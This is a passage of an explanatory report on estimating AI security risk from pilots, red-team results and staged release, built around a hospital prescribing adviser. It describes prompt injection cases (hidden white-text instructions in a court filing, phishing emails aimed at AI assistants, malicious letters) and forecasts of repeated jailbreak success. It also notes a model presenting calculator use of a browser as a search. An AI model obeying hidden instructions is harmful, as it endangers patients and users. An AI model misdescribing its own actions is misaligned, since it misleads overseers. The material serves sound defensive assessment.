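Even the bound of 3,000 is too optimistic, because the pilot is not a fair sample of general use. The 200 clinicians are volunteers whom the hospital knows. Their queries are real, and Jones and colleagues say that trial data can partly correct for unrealistic test questions but can't account for changes over time. A pilot that runs from April to June would miss the winter, when temporary staff arrive and borrow each other's logins.

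Attackers may also have ignored the pilot or never heard of it. The vitamin seller, for example, would lose money attacking any system with fewer than 500 clinicians. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) proposes measuring security in terms of the attacker's effort, as Ligo and colleagues do for resilience. An owner then has to know how likely a breach is for a given amount of effort, and how much effort attackers will spend in a given period. A penetration test gives some information about the first. The pilot was supposed to measure the second, but 18,000 user-days with no attackers give almost no information about it.

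The rule also assumes that incidents are independent. Littlewood and colleagues expect breaches to come in clusters, because some flaws let an attacker repeat the first success with little extra effort. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models this kind of dependence for software failures by adding a second unknown, the chance that a run fails if the previous run failed.

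If thieves always steal a ward's ten accounts together, as in the earlier example, the pilot contains only 1,800 independent ward-days instead of 18,000 user-days, and the bound rises tenfold, to about 30,000 stolen accounts a year. For risks that depend on how each hospital has set up its import program, a pilot in one hospital is a sample of one. With n = 1, the exact form of the rule, r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), gives a bound of 95%, so a pilot with no incidents is compatible with incidents at 95 of every 100 hospitals.

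After launch, the model, its connections and its attackers will all change. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) lists "Pilot evidence describes fleet operation" among the assumptions that owners should recheck once a system is in use. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) mention methods for applying evidence from an old version of a system to a new one, but these require reason to believe that the change was an improvement.

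Repairs can make a record look cleaner than it is. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) points out that engineers normally redesign a robot after a catastrophic failure, which makes the old data obsolete, so in practice only clean records remain to reason from. If someone attacks the adviser on day 60 of the pilot and engineers repair the flaw that night, the supplier can truthfully report that the current version has never had an incident. That version has run for only 6,000 user-days, so the bound is about 9,000 incidents a year.

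Attackers' methods change too. In August 2026, a judge banned a man from filing court documents electronically because he had hidden instructions in one of them, in white three-point type, telling any AI that read it to take his side. SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection in court* (2026) reports that this was believed to be the first documented attack of its kind on a US court. Two months later, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. A court that piloted an AI assistant in 2024 might well have counted no hidden instructions, but that count would have been a poor guide to 2026. The court might also have missed some in 2024, since people don't usually notice tiny white text.

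### Incidents that nobody notices

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking two questions when a medical study reports no harm: how many patients the researchers followed and for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. The rule of three addresses only the first question.

Starting in 1992, the US Defense Department's information systems agency made 38,000 test attacks on the department's own computers, and 65% of them got in. The organisations under attack detected 988 of the successful attacks, or about 4%, and reported 267, according to *Information Security* (1996), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. If the hospital noticed only 4% of incidents, a pilot that recorded none would be compatible with about 76,000 incidents a year.

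Detection has improved since the 1990s, but it is still slow for the most careful intruders. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers break-ins that Mandiant, the company's security business, investigated in 2025. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in 14%, often to demand a ransom. The median intrusion went undiscovered for 14 days, up from 11 the year before, but the median for espionage was 122 days. A spy who broke into the adviser on the first day of a 90-day pilot would therefore probably still be there, unnoticed, when the hospital judged the pilot successful. These figures exclude intrusions that nobody found.

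Monitoring is also weakest during a pilot, because the alarms are new and nobody yet knows what normal use looks like. The logs may lack detail too. If a log records four wrong recommendations but not the letters the adviser read, nobody can tell whether hidden instructions caused them. Salako and Muhammad studied a similar problem in self-driving cars, where a log may record that a safety monitor failed but not whether it braked needlessly or missed a danger. They found that even cautious use of such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

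Silence from users is weak evidence too. *Missing data as data* compares a city where 99% of residents say they haven't been burgled with one where only 10% say so and the rest don't answer. Both have zero reported burglaries, but the first is much more likely to have had none. The hospital could get better evidence by asking all 200 clinicians each week whether they had seen anything odd, and counting a "no" separately from a missing answer.

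### What more data would cure

| Problem | Would a longer pilot with the same clinicians help? | What would help more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too few user-days | Yes, but it could take 75 years | More users |
| Intruders whom staff find late | Yes, a few extra months would reveal some of them | Searching the logs before declaring the pilot clean |
| Clustered incidents | Partly, because it adds ward-days but no hospitals | More wards and more hospitals |
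| Friendly users | No | Choosing clinicians at random |
| Attackers who ignore small systems | No | Paying testers to attack, or waiting until the system is larger |
| Attacks that staff never notice | No | Better logs and planted attacks |
| Changes after launch | No, the oldest data would describe a system that no longer exists | Measuring again after each change |

A larger pilot can even mislead, because the bound falls whether or not the other problems remain. Ten times as many friendly volunteers would lower the bound to about 300 incidents a year, even if no attacker knew the adviser existed.

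### What a pilot can measure

The hospital can learn more from attempts and near misses than from successful attacks, because there are more of them. A near miss might be a letter whose hidden instruction the adviser ignored, or a stolen password that failed at the second login step. Suppose the hospital checks all 9,000 outside letters in the pilot and finds no hidden instructions. By the rule of three, at most one letter in 3,000 is malicious, so a year of general release could bring up to about 3,000 malicious letters. Testers found that about 2% of such letters work, so the hospital should expect at most about 60 successful attacks through letters that year.

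That is far better than 3,000, but it holds only if the check recognises every hidden instruction, real attackers write letters no better than the testers', and attackers behave the same way towards a large system as towards a small one. The 2% is also uncertain because it came from one success in 50 attempts. That result is compatible with a true rate of 9%, which would mean about 280 successes. Failed attempts can also do harm. Littlewood and colleagues note that someone who has tried many wrong passwords has learned something valuable and could sell the list to another attacker.

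Decoys can help show whether anyone was attacking during a pilot. Begoli, Bridges and colleagues (2021), in *What Clinical Trials Can Teach Us*, suggest testing security tools in a pilot alongside honeypots, which are realistic but undefended computers that serve as a placebo. If attackers break into the decoys and not the protected machines, the protection probably worked. If they leave both alone, the pilot provides little evidence about the protection. Begoli's team had not yet run such a pilot. According to slides from the French laboratory LAAS on a honeypot project, the project was not expected to produce plausible attack rates. A decoy hospital might also attract different people from a real one.

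The hospital can measure how quickly its staff notice planted attacks without waiting for a real one. Testers could add 40 letters about fictitious patients, each with a harmless hidden instruction, and record how many of the instructions staff notice and how quickly. If staff notice ten, the hospital has a rough basis for assuming that it notices a quarter of real attacks. Ten out of 40 is compatible with a true share from 13% to 41%, so the bound of 12,000 incidents a year could be as low as 7,400 or as high as 24,000.

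A full red-team exercise is more realistic, but it provides only one measurement, too few for statistical inference. One result can still be alarming. In 2023, a CISA red team spent about five months inside a large US federal agency without the agency's defenders noticing, even when a bug in the team's software sent 8 gigabytes of data across the network in an afternoon.

Defenders can also notice an attack without stopping it. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes another exercise in which the defenders found evidence of the red team's first steps but didn't act promptly. That team had got in through a hidden entry point left by an earlier security test, so a hospital that plants attacks must also remove them.

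The hospital can list the **privileges** that each account and program holds on the first day of the pilot, before anyone attacks. It might find that 12 people can edit the shared guideline library when only two need to. Privileges largely determined how far the intruders at the federal agency got. They took full control of one part of the network but couldn't cross into the Windows part without the right passwords. They later got into that part separately by phishing, found a former employee's file of administrator passwords, and then took control of the whole Windows network.

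A list of privileges shows how much damage an intruder could do, but not how often intruders will try. It can also be incomplete. Two of the most powerful accounts in that file had gone more than eight years without a password change and were not enrolled in the agency's identity management system, so a list drawn from that system would have missed both.

**Records from comparable systems** cover real attacks and far more users than any pilot has. A hospital that already runs a similar adviser for 20,000 clinicians collects more user-days in one day than this pilot does in 90. But its software, staff and attackers may differ from the pilot's. Even two versions of Windows differed 18-fold in how quickly users' activity exposed flaws. The record of Utah's prescription-renewal pilot, for example, would be a better guide to another renewal service than to an adviser that reads outside letters.

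Incident records also depend on people choosing to report. Defense Department sites officially reported 559 attacks in 1995, while an agency within the department estimated about 250,000. Drug regulators face the same problem and advise against using voluntary reports to calculate how common a side effect is. Begoli and colleagues add that organisations are reluctant to share data about their networks.

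Together, these measures can replace some guesses with measurements, but none of them gives the rate of successful attacks after release. The hospital can also extrapolate from deliberate attacks.

### A clean pilot as evidence

Ninety days without an incident is some evidence of a low incident rate, and a short Bayesian calculation shows how much. Suppose that before the pilot, the hospital thinks general release is equally likely to bring 3,000, 300 or ten incidents a year. At those rates, the pilot would average 2.96, 0.296 or 0.0099 incidents. The chance of no incidents is e raised to minus the average, which gives 5%, 74% and 99%. Dividing each of these chances by their total gives the new probabilities of the three rates.

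| Incidents a year | Before the pilot | After a clean pilot, if staff notice everything | If staff notice a quarter | If attackers ignore pilots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 | 33% | 3% | 20% | 33% |
| 300 | 33% | 42% | 39% | 33% |
| 10 | 33% | 55% | 42% | 33% |
| Average expected | 1,100 | 220 | 720 | 1,100 |

If staff notice every incident and attackers treat the pilot like any other system, a clean result is good evidence against the worst case. It barely helps distinguish 300 incidents a year from ten, because the pilot would probably be clean at either rate. If attackers ignore pilots, a clean result is equally likely in all three cases, so the hospital learns nothing about the rate.

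The answer also depends on the starting probabilities. If the hospital had started by treating every rate per user-day from 0 to 100% as equally likely, it would expect about 1,000 incidents a year after the same clean pilot, not 220. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that when failures are few or absent, such assumptions can lead to dangerously unsound conclusions. It recommends that assessors state only the beliefs they can justify, then use the starting probabilities that give the least favourable answer consistent with those beliefs.

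A clean record is most useful for deciding on a modest next step. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes this argument about aircraft. A new type might make only 1,000 test flights before certification, while a successful type may go on to make 100 million or more. The tests can't establish safety over all those flights, but they only need to support the first six months with a small fleet. That fleet's record then helps to justify a larger one.

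For the adviser, the pilot's bound allows up to three incidents over the next 90 days if the same 200 clinicians continue, 15 if the group expands to 1,000, and 750 if it expands straight to 50,000. The bound is more reliable for smaller expansions because conditions will be more like those in the pilot.

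## Forecasting a large deployment from a small test

A pilot with no incidents can show that incidents are not extremely common, but not how many a large release will bring. Testers who deliberately attack the system learn more, including which flaws several of them find, how close a failed attack came to working, and whether a goal takes one attempt or hundreds. Statisticians can use these details to forecast how many flaws remain, how dangerous the worst of a million queries will be, and how often an attacker who keeps trying will succeed.

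### Flaws that nobody has reported yet

Suppose testers send the hospital group 40 reports about 22 different flaws in the prescribing adviser.

| Times reported | Flaws | Reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Once | 12 | 12 |
| Twice | 6 | 12 |
| Four times | 4 | 16 |
| Total | 22 | 40 |

The Good-Turing estimator uses the flaws reported once to estimate the chance that the next report will describe a new flaw:

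chance of a new flaw ≈ flaws reported once ÷ all reports = 12 ÷ 40 = 30%

This works because a report picked at random from the 40 has a 12 in 40 chance of being the only report of its flaw, and that flaw would be new to anyone who had read only the other 39. According to *Besting Good--Turing* (2025), the statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 after working on it with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre.

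A related estimator, devised by the statistician Anne Chao to count the species that a wildlife survey has missed, gives a minimum for the number of unreported flaws:

unreported flaws ≥ (flaws reported once)² ÷ (2 × flaws reported twice) = 144 ÷ 12 = 12

The adviser therefore has at least about 34 flaws. If the 12 unreported flaws are equally easy to find, the 30% splits evenly among them, giving each a 2.5% chance of appearing in any one report. Another 40 reports would then reveal seven or eight of them, and the chance that the next report describes a new flaw would fall to about 11%.

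*STADS* (2018) brought these methods from ecology into software testing, where a program sends huge numbers of random inputs and each kind of behaviour counts as a species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that the estimate is useful even when tests have found no errors. Suppose testers sort the adviser's answers to 4,000 letters into kinds, all of them harmless, and 20 kinds appear only once. The next letter has about a 0.5% chance of producing a new kind of answer. Any dangerous answer would be a new kind, so its chance is no higher. The rule of three gives a tighter limit here, so Good-Turing is more useful once testers have found some flaws.

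Forty reports are too few for a precise estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds however common or rare the individual flaws are. At 95% confidence, the true chance is within 83 percentage points of the estimate for 40 reports, which is too wide to be useful, and within 8 points for 4,000. A less conservative approximation gives a range of roughly 8% to 52% for the 40 reports.

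The reports also have to be independent, and security reports often aren't. If a bounty pays only the first finder and nobody else reports, every flaw will appear once and the estimate will be 100%. If testers share notes and all report the same flaws, the estimate will be too low. The hospital has to decide what counts as the same flaw, which is hard for hidden instructions because any number of wordings can exploit one weakness. Good-Turing therefore works better for configuration mistakes and unprotected connections than for prompt injection.

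### The worst query in a large deployment

For a language model, testers can measure how close each query came to causing a failure. Jones and colleagues, at Anthropic, use this to forecast the highest elicitation probability among many queries from the highest ones in a small test. For the adviser, their method would work as follows:

1. Collect queries of the kind that the adviser will receive, say 1,000 of them.
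2. Measure each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that it produces a specified bad answer. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word fragment, so testers with access to those numbers can multiply them to get the probability of an exact sentence. They can measure a chance of one in a million without asking a million times.
3. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
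4. Take the ten highest scores and plot them against the logarithm of the number of queries. The highest of 1,000 scores is roughly the one-in-1,000 score, and the tenth highest is roughly the one-in-100 score. Fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release, and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century. It shows that the highest values drawn from many different distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which gives a straight line on this scale.

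Suppose the top 1% of queries each have a p of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% each have a p of at least one in 10,000. A line through those two points gives the rest of this table.

| Number of queries | −log p | Score | Highest p to expect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.21 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.14 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
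| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.09 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 90 million (forecast) | 1.24 | −0.21 | 29% |

Each tenfold increase in queries cuts −log p by a third. Each of the 1,000 test queries is unlikely to produce a bad answer if sent once, but 100,000 queries should include one that fails about once in 60 tries. The last row, which covers 90 days of general release, is mainly a warning. It extrapolates the line 90,000-fold, whereas Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of up to about 1,000-fold.

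Their main experiments covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries about each, and the team used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and the versions of both before safety training. For comparison, the team also tried a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores rather than a line to the top ten. The table gives average errors.

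| Result | Line through the top ten | Log-normal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error for the worst query | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Forecasts of the worst query that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Error for the share of queries above a chosen p | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Error for the chance of at least one bad answer, from 1,000 test queries | 20-fold | 300-fold |

A minority of very bad forecasts raised the average error to a factor of 50, but 72% of the forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of ten. Most of the probabilities were tiny, and a 50-fold error matters less at one in a billion than at one in 100. The log-normal method did worse because it relies on typical queries, which contain little information about the most dangerous ones.

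These experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence or keyword, but a model can express the same dangerous advice in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the team let a model answer freely and counted the answers that contained a keyword. Forecasts of whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of its attempts were correct 75% of the time.

Measuring free-form answers requires repeating each query many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of repetitions by sampling from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more readily, then correcting for the alteration. If the copy is 100 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, each such answer counts as one hundredth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one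 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's inner workings, which the hospital has if the adviser runs on an openly available model.

Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording of a query could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A hospital that measured this probability only for "What dose of warfarin?" would know little about the probability for "How much warfarin should she have?"

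### Queries missing from the test

The forecast can also fail because the test contains no example of the most dangerous kind of query. In the earlier example, the dangerous queries were those with kidney results in an odd format, which made up one query in 500,000. A test of 1,000 queries has a 0.2% chance of including one. The line would almost certainly describe only the other queries, however well it fitted them, but the system would receive about 180 of the dangerous ones in 90 days of general release.

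Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the chance that a model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated this chance for the worst prompt in all 11 models they tried. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the worst of another 2,050.

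Their analysis explains why the two sets of results differ. Chance variation in the top ten scores tends to make the forecast too high. If the true curve bends away from a straight line, the forecast can be too high or too low. A rare kind of query missing from the test makes the forecast too low. Queries that one model writes from one set of instructions, like those in the Anthropic experiments, may contain fewer surprises than queries from the public.

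No forecaster can predict a rare kind of query from common queries that share nothing with it. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose retraining the model until its scores on a small set of queries predict its scores on a large one. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold and made the worst leaks far less likely.

The training can make a model more predictable by making it worse. In one version without a safeguard, the forecast improved but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to more than 50%. The method has worked on models with up to 8 billion parameters, and the developer still needs a large set of queries for the training.

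### From a hundred attempts to a thousand

An attacker with a fixed goal cares less about the worst query than about how many attempts he will need to reach it. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the share of goals that an attacker will reach at least once if he makes N attempts at each.

They start by making n attempts at every goal and counting the successes. They then assume that the goals' chances of success per attempt follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. They choose the values that make the observed counts most likely. For large N, the forecast is

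share of goals reached ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) ÷ Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. A small α means that many goals are nearly impossible, so the share rises slowly. The version that usually worked best starts from the measured share and doesn't need β:

share reached in N attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − share reached in n attempts) × (n ÷ N)^α

Suppose testers choose 50 harmful changes to the adviser's advice and make 100 attempts at each. They achieve 20 of the changes (40%) at least once, and the fitted α is 0.3. With 1,000 attempts at each, the forecast share achieved is 1 − 0.6 × 0.1^0.3, or about 70%. With 10,000 attempts, it is about 85%.

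Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests, using three kinds of attack, two models and two automated judges. Their predictions for 1,000 attempts, extrapolated from 100, were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true rate, was off by 12.04 points. It predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed, so it misses those that take more attempts. The 1.66-point average somewhat overstates the accuracy of Feng's method, because in several of the 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, the attacker succeeded on nearly every request, which left little room for error. The largest error was about six points.

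The number of attempts can also change which attack looks most dangerous. Against GPT-4.1 mini, an attack that randomly altered letters and capitals was at first less successful than one that used a specially trained model, but it was more successful by the fifteenth attempt. A tester who made only one attempt per goal would have warned the hospital about the attack that was less dangerous over repeated attempts.

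The formula can also estimate how many attempts are needed to reach a given success rate. For one attack on Llama 3.1 8B, it predicted that reaching 95% of the goals would take 466 attempts at each, and the actual number was 484. For another attack, it predicted 382, and the actual number was 320. If the adviser were similar, a limit of 200 queries a day would delay an attacker with one account and one goal by about two days.

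### The dispute over power laws

The forecast above follows a power law, so every tenfold increase in attempts cuts the share of unreached goals by the same factor, in the example from 60% to 30% and then to 15%. Several teams had seen this pattern in experiments. It was puzzling because the chance that every attempt at a single goal fails drops exponentially as attempts increase, which is much faster than a power law.

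*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the slow decline comes from averaging over goals of very different difficulty. Suppose three goals have success rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1% per attempt.

| Attempts at each goal | Average chance that a goal is still unreached |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 75% |
| 100 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 12% |
| 10,000 | 0.002% |

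Up to 1,000 attempts, each tenfold increase brings the failure rate for about one more goal close to zero, and the average failure rate across goals declines gradually. If there were always enough harder goals, this decline could continue as a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that this happens only if the distribution of success rates across goals follows a power law near zero.

Earlier forecasters drew a straight line through the first few points on a logarithmic graph. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) object that the points aren't independent, because they all come from the same attempts, and that the early part of a curve can have a different slope from the later part. They had already proposed fitting a Beta distribution to the counts. They also recommend spending most of the attempts on the hardest goals.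 For example, if a letter has changed the adviser's recommendation in 15 of 20 attempts, another 80 attempts would add little to the forecast.

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that there is no fixed power law. He made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 400 harmful requests on two openly available Qwen models. The power, which would stay constant under a fixed power law, rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 after a few hundred. This fits a distribution with fewer nearly impossible goals than the Beta distribution implies. If Biroli is right, a forecast with a fixed power will understate what a very persistent attacker can achieve.

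Biroli also disputes a report by Halder and colleagues that the power law eventually gives way to an exponential decline. The last row of the table shows how this could happen without any change in the model. Once only the hardest of the three goals remains, the average has to fall exponentially, because there is no harder goal to slow the decline. Biroli drew random subsets of his 400 requests and found that the exponential decline began later in larger subsets, which is good evidence that the size of the test set caused it.

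Biroli's forecasts were more accurate than the Beta method's for large extrapolations. From 100 attempts to 10,000, his forecasts of the share of unreached goals were off by a factor of about 1.2 for both Qwen models, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta method. On one of the two models, the methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. These results are compatible with Feng's success at 1,000 and suggest that the Beta method is reasonable for a tenfold extrapolation but doubtful for a hundredfold one. All of Biroli's models were fairly small, and most of his attacks added random noise inside the model, which an outsider can't do.

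The dispute matters less to the hospital than to researchers. If the Beta method predicts that 15% of harmful changes will remain unachieved after 10,000 attempts and the true figure is 8%, the adviser has a serious security problem either way. The difference matters if the hospital is relying on a particular change, such as a fatal dose, to be among the 15%.

### Conditions that a release can break

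All these methods assume that test queries resemble later ones. The best evidence on this comes from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), in which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI checked forecasts against real releases. They took conversations with an existing model, removed the last reply from each, had the new model write a replacement, and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI reports in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that it uses the method alongside red-teaming.

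Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting how often it would use a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, which was 21 times as common as predicted. The error came mainly from differences between the test setup and the live system, rather than from changes in what users asked. Williams and colleagues estimate that if the test setup had copied the live system perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

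That is encouraging for a hospital that replays real questions from the pilot through a new version of the adviser. But overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. They were better in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The method would also miss new kinds of question, such as those from patients if the hospital group opened the adviser to them.

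**Attackers who learn** from earlier attempts make the forecasts even less reliable. Kazdan and colleagues exclude attacks that use the result of one attempt to improve the next, Jones and colleagues study only attackers who don't adapt, and Biroli's model doesn't cover attacks that improve step by step. If each malicious letter has a 1% chance of working, the vitamin seller has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. If he learns enough from each failure to add a tenth of a percentage point to his chance on the next attempt, his chance of at least one success rises to 99.8%. Real attackers may learn much faster, as Nasr and colleagues did when they designed attacks for particular defences.

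Changes to the system can make a forecast obsolete even if the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more within one model's release than between models, partly because the developers kept updating the system prompt. If the hospital adds a sentence to the adviser's system prompt, it should measure the elicitation probabilities again.

**Errors by an automated judge** especially distort forecasts of rare events. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, an attack that can never succeed will appear to succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts 63% of the time. Testers also can't measure a true rate of one in a million with this judge, because false alarms would outnumber real failures by 1,000 to one. Biroli had people check 500 answers without knowing the judges' verdicts. Only 14% of the answers his main judge had flagged from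 one model were harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. His formula still extrapolated well with either judge, but it was forecasting how often the judge would flag an answer, not how often the model would do harm.

Even the judge's settings can change the measured success rate. When Monteuuis and colleagues made their judge's verdicts more random, one attack's success rate over ten verdicts fell from 86% to 32%. Testers should choose these settings before collecting the data for a forecast and keep them the same throughout.

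### Decisions that a forecast can support

| Decision | Helpful forecast | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether to pay for more testing | The chance that the next report describes a new flaw | Flaws that this kind of tester never finds |
| Which of two models to use in the adviser | The worst-query forecast for both, from the same queries | Attacks designed for the chosen model |
| Whether a limit on queries would help | The number of attempts needed to reach most goals | Attackers with several accounts |
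| Whether to repair a weakness before release | The share of harmful changes an attacker would achieve in 1,000 attempts | How many attackers will try |

A bad forecast is a stronger reason to delay than a good forecast is to go ahead. If 100 attempts imply that a patient attacker will achieve 70% of the harmful changes, the hospital has reason to delay whether the true figure is 65% or 75%. A forecast of 0.1% is less reassuring than it looks, because the true figure would be higher if the test missed some kinds of query or if attackers learn.

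Forecasts are more reliable for comparing two models than for giving absolute figures, because some errors affect both models in the same way if they face the same queries and the same judge. Jones and colleagues used forecasts to choose between a cheap model and an expensive one for writing attacks. They chose correctly 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the two results differed by more than 100-fold. A hospital could therefore use a forecast to identify a much safer model, but not to choose between two similar ones.

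These methods improve the estimate of the chance that each attempt succeeds, which is only one term in the simple model of exposure. They don't forecast the number of attacks. Elicitation probabilities also don't help forecast attacks that use a stolen password or an unpatched server, because those attacks don't depend on what the model writes.

If, before release, the hospital writes down how many wrong doses it expects and how it will count them, it can quickly find out whether the forecast was wrong. Suppose it expects five in a million ordinary queries, which is one day of general use. If staff find 50 on the first day, at least one assumption behind the forecast has failed, and they can switch the adviser off before working out which.

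## Release in stages and the rules that govern it

The hospital group can control how fast the prescribing adviser's exposure grows, even though it can't know that exposure before release. In a staged release, the group limits how many clinicians use the adviser and what the adviser may do. It watches for attacks and tests again before raising a limit, so a flaw that appears early will harm fewer patients.

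### Phases borrowed from clinical trials

In 2021, Begoli and colleagues proposed four phases, modelled on vaccine trials, for testing AI tools that defend computer networks:

1. Experts examine the design and run small tests.
2. Testers attack the tool in a laboratory, including with methods aimed at AI.
3. The tool runs in realistic conditions, against a mix of threats chosen to match those found outside.
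4. Customers use it under continuous monitoring, and the maker can recall it.

The team had already done something like the first two phases for US government sponsors. It interviewed a few dozen companies, but salesmanship often obscured the technical merits, so it also ran laboratory experiments. In one, it tested malware detectors on 100,000 files.

The comparison with vaccines is limited because an attacker, unlike a virus, can choose when to act. The vitamin seller might find a flaw during the pilot and save it until 50,000 clinicians use the adviser. Engineers also keep changing software between phases, whereas a vaccine stays the same. Begoli and colleagues acknowledge that recalls are hard in cybersecurity, because customers are tied to contracts and reluctant to write off money they have spent. Before signing a contract for an adviser, a hospital should therefore secure the right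 to switch it off.

### Stages for the prescribing adviser

The fourth phase of the 2021 proposal covers the whole deployment. The hospital group could divide it into smaller steps, such as these invented ones, each lasting at least 90 days:

| Stage | Clinicians | Hospitals | What the adviser may do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 200 | 1 | Suggest a drug and dose |
| 2 | 1,000 | 5 | The same |
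| 3 | 10,000 | 20 | The same |
| 4 | 10,000 | 20 | Also prepare prescriptions for signature |
| 5 | 50,000 | 100 | The same as in stage 4 |

The plan never adds users and permissions at the same time, so if incidents rose in stage 4, the group would have good reason to suspect the new permission.

The more a release expands at each stage, the more incidents remain possible after a stage with none recorded. By the rule of three, if staff record no incidents in one stage and the next has k times as many user-days, the next could still have about 3k incidents. A tenfold expansion could therefore lead to about 30 incidents, or 120 if staff notice only a quarter of them.

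The group should approve each expansion only after staff have searched the logs, noticed most of the attacks that testers planted, and repaired any serious flaws. Testers should also have repeated their attacks on the version that the next stage will use. An absence of reported incidents is not enough. If these conditions are not met, the current stage should continue, regardless of the launch date.

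Clinicians go without the adviser's benefits while they wait for it. Suppose it prevents one serious prescribing error per 100,000 user-days. The staged plan provides 11.6 million fewer user-days over the next 270 days than a full release straight after the pilot, so it prevents about 116 fewer errors. If a successful attack does as much harm as one such error, the delay is worthwhile only if general release would bring more than about 180 incidents a year. The earlier Bayesian example gave an average of 220 after a clean pilot if staff notice everything, and 720 if they notice a quarter. On those figures the delay is worthwhile, though only narrowly in the first case. The calculation leaves out what the group learns from each stage, which favours waiting a little more.

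### When to test again

Some changes make an old test result unreliable:

| Change | What may be different | New test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New model | How often hidden instructions work | All saved attacks, and new ones designed for this model |
| New connection, such as another hospital's records | The routes by which outside text arrives | Attacks through that route, on a copy |
| New permission | The harm that an old attack can do | A fresh impact assessment and attempts to misuse the permission |
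| Edited system prompt or filter | The adviser's response to old attacks | Saved attacks, run automatically before the edit goes live |
| Fivefold rise in users, or a new kind of user | Who attacks, and how hard | A revised threat model and a test with a larger budget |
| New attack on a similar product | What attackers know | That attack and variants of it, within days |

A rise in users can be a reason to retest software even if the software hasn't changed. Attacking the adviser becomes profitable for the vitamin seller once more than 500 clinicians use it, so a test that left him out of the threat model would be out of date by stage 2.

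The group can't afford a full test after every change. The test scoped earlier needs three people for 15 days. At an assumed $2,000 per person per day, plus $3,000 of AI usage, it costs $93,000. Twelve a year would cost about $1.1 million, more than twice the $500,000 security budget assumed earlier. Rerunning saved attacks is much cheaper, so the group could do that after every edit and keep full tests for new models, connections and permissions.

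### When to step back

The group should choose its stopping conditions before launch, when nobody yet has to defend a decision to continue. It might agree on these:

- If an attack changes a drug or dose, engineers close the route it used for everyone that day.
- If staff miss more than half of the planted attacks, the expansion stops, and the stage doesn't count towards a clean record.
- If a new model falls for an attack that the old one resisted, the old one returns.
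- If wrong doses reach ten times the forecast, the adviser goes off until engineers know why.

Removing a permission is often less disruptive than removing users. If outside letters contain hidden instructions, engineers can block the adviser from reading those letters while all 10,000 clinicians keep using it for other questions. Engineers should practise these steps, because they can return to an older model only if someone has kept a working copy.

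### Utah's prescription pilot

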